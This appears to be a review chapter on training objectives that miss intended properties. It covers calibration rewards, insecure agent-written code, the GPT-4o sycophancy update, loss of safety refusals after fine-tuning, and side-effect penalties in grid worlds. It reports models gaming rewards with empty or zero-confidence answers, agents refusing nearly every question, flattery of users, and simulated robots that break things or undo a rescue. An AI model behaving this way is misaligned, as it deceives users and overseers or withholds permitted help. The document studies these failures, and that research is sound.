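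If the reward consists only of the Brier score, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $-p(1-p)$. The maximum is 0, which the model can reach by giving an answer that is sure to be right with full confidence or one that is sure to be wrong with zero confidence. The second is much easier. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this reward cut accuracy to almost zero on every set of questions. When Damani and colleagues continued training their right-or-wrong model with the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

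The collapse did not occur when the Brier reward was applied only to the analysis and confidence, leaving the answer out of the training. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with calibration errors of 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the other tasks. This method does not require a safe weight, but it produced worse calibration than training for both goals together.

### Paying a model to refuse

Right-or-wrong training can affect whether models decline questions that have no answer, as well as how much confidence they state. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested this independently, using three sets of such questions to measure how often four language models refused to answer before and after reinforcement learning. Refusals fell significantly for all four. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more directly than the calibration results do, because here training reduced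 a behaviour that the models already had.

The same paper describes adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training. On these, the model earns 1 for answering exactly "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The designers must know which problems are unanswerable, and if refusing an answerable problem earns nothing, the model still has an incentive to guess at hard answerable problems.

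A simpler option is to give a fixed reward for any refusal. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 0.5, so the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Accuracy on HotpotQA remained good at 62.1%, but when they told the model to answer everything and state its confidence, its calibration errors were 0.31 and 0.35. They suggest that the refusal reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above the threshold. They also warn that a model that learns to refuse hard questions may stop practising them.

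Even a tiny reward for refusing can have this effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, models that look up information before they answer, with a reward of 0.05 for refusing. In principle, an agent should then benefit from refusing only when its chance of success is below 5%. But an agent trained from scratch ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent may well succeed less than 5% of the time, and if it responds by refusing everything, it never gets the practice it would need to raise its success rate above that threshold.

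## Code that passes its tests and is insecure

Programming tasks suit verifiable rewards because developers can check a program by running it. The reward usually depends on *functional tests*, each of which supplies an input and checks that the program does what the user asked for. Developers compare finished models in much the same way. But a program's security depends on how it handles inputs it should reject, such as a forged message. If no test includes such an input, a model can get a perfect score for code that an attacker could exploit.

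### A missing check on input

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, for a function that stores a user's text in the header of a web response. The header is a list of settings, one per line. The model's function stored whatever text it received and passed the functional tests, which used ordinary values. But a line break in the text starts a new line in the header, so a malicious user could add their own settings. A safe function rejects any text that contains a line break, and none of the model's five attempts included this check.

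The safe and unsafe functions do the same thing with every ordinary value, so more tests of such values would not reveal the difference. A functional reward may even favour the unsafe one. Suppose 5% of the checks a model writes are too strict and reject a valid value that appears in the tests. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, programs with a check receive 0.95 on average, while programs without a check receive 1.

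Security checks can also be too strict. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave the model descriptions of relevant security weaknesses, its new functions checked for line breaks, but four out of five also rejected a valid list of languages and so failed the functional tests. A reward based on functional tests would have scored the failing functions below the unsafe originals.

CWEval is a benchmark of 119 tasks with separate tests for function and security. Across four open models, 29.2% of the programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests. Security tests are also insufficient on their own, because a program that does nothing passes all of them. Researchers therefore count the programs that pass both kinds of test.

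### How large the gap is

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six current coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, the researchers removed the flawed code from its project and asked an agent to write a replacement. They did this at three scales (single functions, whole files and a large part of the project), giving 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security, and the agents could not see the tests. The researchers had checked that the original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that its repaired version passed both.

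With one attempt per task, the agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of passing both. No agent wrote secure, working code at all three scales for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities.

These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday code. Every task comes from code where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured large projects and complicated repairs. Wu and colleagues also found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as who may delete a record. A careful human programmer might get these wrong too, although a human could ask what the policy is.

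Coding agents have improved much more at writing working code than at making it secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks. The best of 12 agents wrote working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 11.8%, so about 21% of its working solutions were secure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues later ran GPT 5.6 Sol on the same tasks (*AuraForge*, 2026). It wrote working code for 84.4% and code that was also secure for 21.5%, so about 25% of its working solutions were secure. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations may have used different agent software and rules.

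Warning the agent does not solve the problem. In slides on SusVibes, Zhao reports that hints about likely weaknesses raised the secure rate by only about 3 percentage points and lowered the functional rate by as much as 7.

### Passing every test and failing most attacks

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, asked 15 models to write four kinds of network software. Each model had three tries at each kind under three conditions:

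- It received a description of the required behaviour and had one attempt, with no tests.
- It could also run five to eight public tests, none of which contained an attack, and had up to three rounds of repairs.
- It had the same tests and repairs, plus a full list of security rules.

The 540 tries produced 513 programs. The researchers then attacked each program in four or nine ways, depending on its kind.

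The most striking failures came from Kimi-2.6, which wrote three programs to reassemble messages that arrive in pieces. The model had public tests but no full list of security rules. All three programs passed every public test, yet 8 of 9 attacks succeeded against each of the first two, and 6 of the 7 attacks with a clear result succeeded against the third. A safe program discards a message if its pieces overlap, but these programs sorted the pieces and joined them without checking for overlap. When the same model received the full security rules, two of the nine attacks succeeded against one of its three programs, and none succeeded against the other two.

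Kimi-2.6 was an extreme case, since the median model's programs resisted every attack of this kind under the same condition. A technical note supplied with the task listed the overlap rule, so the failure was not due to an incomplete specification. Kimi-2.6 did not follow the rule, and no public test enforced it.

Li and colleagues also report a case in which testing seemed to make code less secure. MiniMax-2.5 was asked to write programs that forward web requests. When it worked without tests, 25% of attacks on its programs succeeded. When it could run the tests and repair its programs, 42% did. The researchers suggest that repairs aimed at passing the tests can introduce new weaknesses.

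The evidence for this is very weak. Each percentage comes from about 12 attacks, four on each of three programs, so successes rose from roughly three to five. If testing made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about two-thirds of the time. For the median model, the tests changed the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points on any of the four kinds of software. The experiment also gave feedback on individual programs without changing the models' parameters, so it does not show what training on such tests would do.

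A larger result from the same experiment suggests that models often leave out defences they know about. One kind of program looked up internet addresses. A standard defence against forged replies is to randomly capitalise letters in each query and reject any reply that does not repeat the pattern. When the researchers asked 14 models which security checks such a program needs, 13 mentioned this defence at least once in three answers. But all 42 of the models' programs lacked it, even with the full security rules, which happened not to include it. After the researchers added a paragraph that required it, the corresponding attack succeeded in 13 of 38 cases instead of 42 of 42. An attack that the paragraph did not address still succeeded 24% of the time.

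### Insecure habits or an incomplete objective?

Models may write insecure code because they learned from insecure code written by people. Li and colleagues cite an early study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which about 40% of the assistant's 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The model behind Copilot had learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text in public code, so a reward for passing tests cannot explain those flaws.

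Current agents also imitate flawed code that they find in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and flawed in the other. The rate at which agents wrote secure code was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed. The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks that involved writing a new web application, where flawed neighbouring applications lowered the rate of secure, working code by 3.4 points compared with no neighbours.

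The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks. Lack of knowledge was therefore often not the reason for the flaw, as with the missing defence in Li and colleagues' experiment. The study concerns code that the agent reads during a task, so it is only indirect evidence about what models learn from training text.

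Both explanations could be true, since rewarding code for passing functional tests does not discourage insecure habits that never cause a test to fail. To distinguish them, researchers could train one copy of a model on functional tests alone and another on functional and security tests, then compare how often each copy's working code is secure. Four recent experiments added security to training, but none of their main comparisons includes a copy trained on function alone, so they can show whether adding security helps but not whether functional training makes code less secure.

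### Adding security to training

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a very small model, with the reward

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}.$$

The functional part of the reward gave partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something, and full credit for passing every test. The security part came from Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns without running it. The evaluation used 20 competition problems per model, and the best version passed at least one test on only one of them. Bandit flagged none of the programs, including those from the model before reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides no evidence that the security part helped.

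The formula also rewards programs for doing very little. An empty program parses, runs without error and contains no risky patterns, so it would score $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.64$ out of 1.

*AuraForge* used security tests to choose examples for a model to imitate. It did not use the tests as a reward, which it leaves to future work. The researchers built 679 tasks from real projects, had stronger models attempt them, and kept the solutions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that passed both functional and security tests. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, to reproduce them.

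Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did use security tests as a reward in *SecureVibe*, which trained the larger Qwen 3.5 35B. They first trained the model to imitate examples of secure coding, security planning and writing security tests. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing both the functional and security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional tests, and a negative reward for failing both. They evaluated the model on AutoBaxBench, where agents build web applications from scratch, and PatchEval-Gen, where they add features to existing projects.

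The last column of the table divides the combined rate by the functional rate, which separates better security from better programming.

| Model | Test set | Functional | Functional and secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes | 12.9% | 2.1% | 16% |
| After AuraForge training | SusVibes | 28.0% | 5.9% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | AutoBaxBench | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% |
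| After SecureVibe imitation | AutoBaxBench | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% |
| After SecureVibe reinforcement learning | AutoBaxBench | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | PatchEval-Gen | 58.3% | 13.3% | 23% |
| After SecureVibe imitation | PatchEval-Gen | 62.0% | 12.7% | 20% |
| After SecureVibe reinforcement learning | PatchEval-Gen | 60.7% | 14.0% | 23% |

AuraForge increased the number of SusVibes tasks solved with secure, working code, but only from 4 to 11 out of 186. The increase in working code alone would have produced about two-thirds of that gain if the secure share had stayed at 16%. The model was learning from a stronger programmer, and it might have improved nearly as much by imitating solutions that nobody had tested for security. On 82 other tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript, secure solutions rose from 0 to 7 and working ones from 10 to 30.

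SecureVibe's gains on AutoBaxBench were much larger, and working code also became more secure, but this happened during the imitation stage. The reinforcement learning that followed produced slightly more working code without raising the share that was secure. On PatchEval-Gen, the whole procedure raised the combined rate by 0.7 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two test sets partly to how often the model succeeded during training. About 30% of its attempts on AutoBaxBench passed both sets of tests, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, this method favours the better attempts at each task, so it cannot favour security when no attempt is secure.

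They therefore tried another method. They gave a copy of the model hints about the specific vulnerability in each task, and trained the original to match the copy's output without seeing the hints. This raised the combined rate on PatchEval-Gen to 15.3%. On 78 SusVibes tasks with kinds of weakness absent from the training data, it raised the rate from 7.7% to 19.2%, compared with 15.4% for the version trained with the reward. However, writing the hints requires already knowing the vulnerability in each training task.

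A security reward can also be a poor proxy for security. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward that weighted functional tests and security equally. They compared three ways of scoring security: a program that analyses code without running it, a second network trained to judge code, and a method that runs attacks and looks for harmful effects. The table shows how often code from the resulting models passed separate tests of both function and security.

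| Source of the security score | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis without running it | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Second network | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Running attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |

The training reward rose in every case. But when the smaller model was trained on either of the first two scores, its performance on the separate tests eventually fell while the reward kept rising. Running attacks gave better results but is also an incomplete measure. The method gives full marks whenever it finds no violation, even if none of its attacks worked properly, because Le and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising correct code.

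### Working code that is hard to maintain

Functional tests also don't measure maintainability, or how easily other programmers can understand and change the code later. An agent might copy the same 30 lines into six places instead of writing them once as a shared function. Both versions pass the same tests, but anyone who later finds a mistake in the copied lines has to fix it in six places. The project's maintainers might therefore refuse to accept the copied version, even though it works.

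Maintainability is harder to turn into a reward than security. A developer can test a program's security by attacking it as soon as the model has written it, but the problems caused by untidy code may not appear until someone tries to change it months later. Training for maintainability would have to rely on a proxy, such as how closely new code follows the style of the existing project.

That proxy can conflict with security. Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the existing code style made them copy vulnerabilities more often. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

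## Chat assistants that lose candour or safety in further training

No automatic test can measure whether a chat assistant's advice is tactful, honest or useful, so developers train assistants on people's judgements of the assistants' answers. People often like to hear that they are right, and an assistant trained to please them may learn to flatter. Developers and their customers also train finished assistants on ordinary tasks, such as summarising conversations. Some assistants then refuse fewer dangerous requests, even though the new data contain nothing dangerous.

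### How preferences become a reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually begins with people comparing two answers to the same request and choosing the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

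$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Suppose one answer praises a user's business plan and another points out a flaw, and 60% of raters choose the praise. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the praise higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Training then pushes the assistant towards praise in every conversation of this kind, although 40% of the raters chose the criticism. The raters chose before anyone had tried the plan, so the reward would be the same if the plan later failed.

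### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term *sycophancy* for an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

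OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning then combines several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

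Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total score is 0.14 lower than the candid one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 higher, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

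The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the users' approval and released the update.

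The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and that measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions.

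In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The software developer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). The longer account is still OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI gave no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

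### Fewer refusals after harmless training

The GPT-4o update contained a signal that sometimes favoured agreement, but an assistant can also lose a property even when nothing in the training data opposes that property. *Fine-tuning* continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. The original developer has normally trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the customer who fine-tunes it may assume it will keep refusing them.

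Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this assumption with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, taken from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of replies rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

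Newer models can lose far more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, with *LoRA*, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

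| Model and method | Harmful replies: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

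Some of these models lost much of their general ability. Few companies would deploy the Llama model that scored 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Qwen is more worrying because after 100 examples its MMLU score had fallen by under 5 points, while its rate of harmful replies had risen by 56 points. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues also tested versions that had first been trained on 256 or about 10,000 examples of safe behaviour. None of these gave harmful replies at the start, but after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples they gave harmful replies to between 59.6% and 85.7% of the requests.

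Other experiments found little lasting damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four small models on school mathematics, science and reading questions, then tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Two models with about 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they had started. The smallest model became less safe, and a Qwen model that started out fairly unsafe improved.

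They also found that some apparent losses of safety were not real. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. These replies don't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard, the program that judged them, classified many as unsafe. Results also differed between Llama Guard, which judged whether a reply was harmful, and another program, which judged whether the model had complied with the request.

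Results differ even between nearly identical experiments. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw little lasting change in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on tasks that included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety from the same combination of model, method and data. Differences in the training settings, harmful requests and judges may explain this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found mixed results among medically trained models. The UltraMedical family was safer than the general models it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

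### Why refusals are easy to lose

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is the average of

$$-\log p(\text{example answer} \mid \text{request})$$

over the new examples. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, a model that has stopped refusing such requests gets the same loss as one that still refuses them. Nothing in the objective holds the old behaviour in place.

This explains why refusals are unprotected, but not why they degrade more than other unprotected abilities. Guo and colleagues trained models to answer science questions and then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. The fine-tuning loss ignored these questions too, but this ability degraded much less than refusals did.

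Refusal may be more fragile because it depends heavily on an answer's first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original Llama-2, which had received no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned from its training text how an apology usually continues.

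A language model writes each word in the light of the previous ones, so

$$p(\text{whole answer}) = p(\text{opening}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening}).$$

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model less likely to start complying with a harmful request, even if it remains about as likely to continue once it has started. The examples in Alpaca and similar collections go straight to a helpful answer, so training on them plausibly makes the model less likely to open with an apology, whatever the request. If safety training changed little beyond the opening words, this shift is enough to undo it.

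Guo and colleagues' results on recovery support this account. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model that had received the most safety training gave harmful replies to 59.6% of requests. Starting its replies with an apology reduced this to 2.1% with no further training, so the model could evidently still refuse. But in the version with 256 safety examples, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words are not the whole explanation.

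They offer a more specific theory, that fine-tuning disturbs the last layers of the network, where a recognised danger is turned into a refusal. As evidence, they report that copying the final layer's output for the first word from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of word, so copying that layer's output would restore the preference wherever in the network fine-tuning had changed it.

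### Training with verifiable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with rewards from automatic checks, left safety largely intact. The rate of harmful replies, averaged over five sets of harmful requests, fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training, but rose by 24.8 points in models trained to imitate worked examples.

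The averages conceal differences between the starting models. The table gives the rates on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics (another algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
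| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement came mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already refused few requests before this training. The other models became slightly less safe on this set, and the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be explained by chance. But imitation did much more damage to the same 32-billion-parameter model.

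Cho and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best possible policy. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that a kind of answer $r$ earns the reward, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for leaving the original model. Training then changes the probability of each kind of answer as follows:

$$p_{\text{new}}(r) \propto p_{\text{old}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

If safe and unsafe answers to a request are equally likely to earn the reward, the formula multiplies both by the same factor and safety does not change. A mathematics reward that gives every reply to a harmful request a zero would meet this condition.

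The condition has to hold almost exactly. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, $\beta$ was 0.001, so an advantage of 0.01 for unsafe answers would multiply their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The formula also describes the best policy for the training questions, which did not include harmful requests. Neither the objective nor the imitation loss specifies how to answer such requests, so the theory does not really explain why one method did less harm than the other.

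A more likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. It typically compares several attempts at the same question, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a habit common to all the attempts is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Imitation trains the model on every word of someone else's answers, including how they begin. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two imitation models also came from other groups that used their own training data, so the data could explain part of the difference. A fairer test would train copies of one model on the same questions with each method.

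### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to mix examples of refusals into the new data, so that the loss includes the missing property. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% without these examples to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding more than 250 examples did not clearly help.

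Guo and colleagues got better results by adding the safety examples afterwards. Ten were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Scores on knowledge and reading tests mostly changed little, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a yes-or-no reading test. A model whose final training consisted entirely of refusals might also refuse harmless requests, which these tests would not reveal.

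Choosing the new data carefully helps less. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to find the Alpaca examples that should interfere least with safety. Llama trained on 100 examples chosen by the better method still gave harmful replies to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% when trained on a random 100.

Another repair changes the loss to protect the opening words. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' version, the usual push to make an example's next word more likely is multiplied by

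$$w = \frac{2}{1+(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\beta}},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the word's probability in the original model and $p_{\text{new}}$ its current probability. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the word becomes more likely than it used to be. The researchers set $\beta$ at 0.5 for the first word, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. (Strictly, these are *tokens*, which may be parts of words.) Once training has tripled a word's probability, $w$ is 0.2 for the second to fifth words and still 0.95 for later ones. The model can therefore learn the content of the new answers while its openings stay close to the original.

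The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems.

| Task | Harmful replies: ordinary loss | Harmful replies: protected openings | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: protected openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
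| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The protection reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks. In mathematics, where ordinary training had harmed safety the least, the model started at a score of 25.5, and the protection removed about a quarter of the improvement it would otherwise have made. A second model, Gemma-1.1-7B, remained almost as safe as before on all the tasks, even when trained with the ordinary loss. A developer might therefore measure how much ordinary training reduces a model's safety before deciding whether to use the protection.

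Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to make refusal depend less on the opening words of an answer, by training the model to return to a refusal after a harmful start. The model then lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Its win rate against a reference model on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *RefusalGuard* instead preserves the internal activity patterns associated with refusal, and reports much better safety after training on GSM8K, with competitive scores on the task.

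The fine-tuned model still needs testing after any of these repairs, because the original developer's results no longer apply to it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring performance on the new task and the coherence of the replies along with safety, so that a broken model is not mistaken for a dangerous one. A test containing only harmful requests can also make a broken model look safe, since a model that answers everything with an apology gets a perfect score. XSTest, one of the benchmarks they drew on, pairs 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that resemble them, so a developer can check for both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

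## Robots in grid worlds: penalising side effects nobody listed

Repairs for fine-tuned assistants depend on the developer knowing that refusals are at risk. An *impact penalty* is meant to prevent harms that nobody has foreseen by lowering a robot's reward for any change it makes to its surroundings.

Most tests use *grid worlds*, simulated rooms in which a robot moves one square at a time. They are far simpler than a home, but a researcher can build a room where the fastest route causes one kind of damage and check whether the robot takes that route.

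In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the robot's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the *state* at step $t$, a full description of the room and the robot. The robot's action is $a_t$, and the ordinary task reward is $r$. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the designer compares the result with. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A poor choice of $d$ or of the baseline can itself cause harm.

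### Why "change nothing" and "keep everything reversible" fail

The simplest penalty counts every difference from the starting state. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested this penalty in a room where a toy train ran round a track. The train's position changed at every step, and the penalty counted that as a difference, so the robot immediately broke the train, which kept it in one place.

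Another idea is to penalise only changes that the robot cannot reverse. But some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A strict rule against such changes would forbid the omelette. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would allow it, but the penalty would reach its maximum as soon as the first egg broke. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that setting the kitchen on fire would then add nothing to the penalty.

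A test called Box shows the same fault. A box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push it down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The robot can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the full penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one, leaving the box stuck in the corner.

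### Three baselines and their faults

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has an incentive to prevent changes that other people make, a fault called *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot could reach its goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. With a penalty that used this baseline and either of the two main measures of change, it took the dish off the belt, because nothing could restore the starting state once the customer had eaten the sushi.

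The *inaction* baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot no longer has a reason to interfere. But if its task is to save a vase about to fall off the belt, the vase breaks in the baseline, and every further step with the vase intact counts as a departure. In several versions of the experiment, the robot took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

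The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing in the latest step. Each action then counts once, and the robot gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, a plain comparison with this baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the program makes the comparison. By the time the vase falls, it would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing in that step. The usual solution is to simulate both versions of the room for some time with the robot idle and compare the results.

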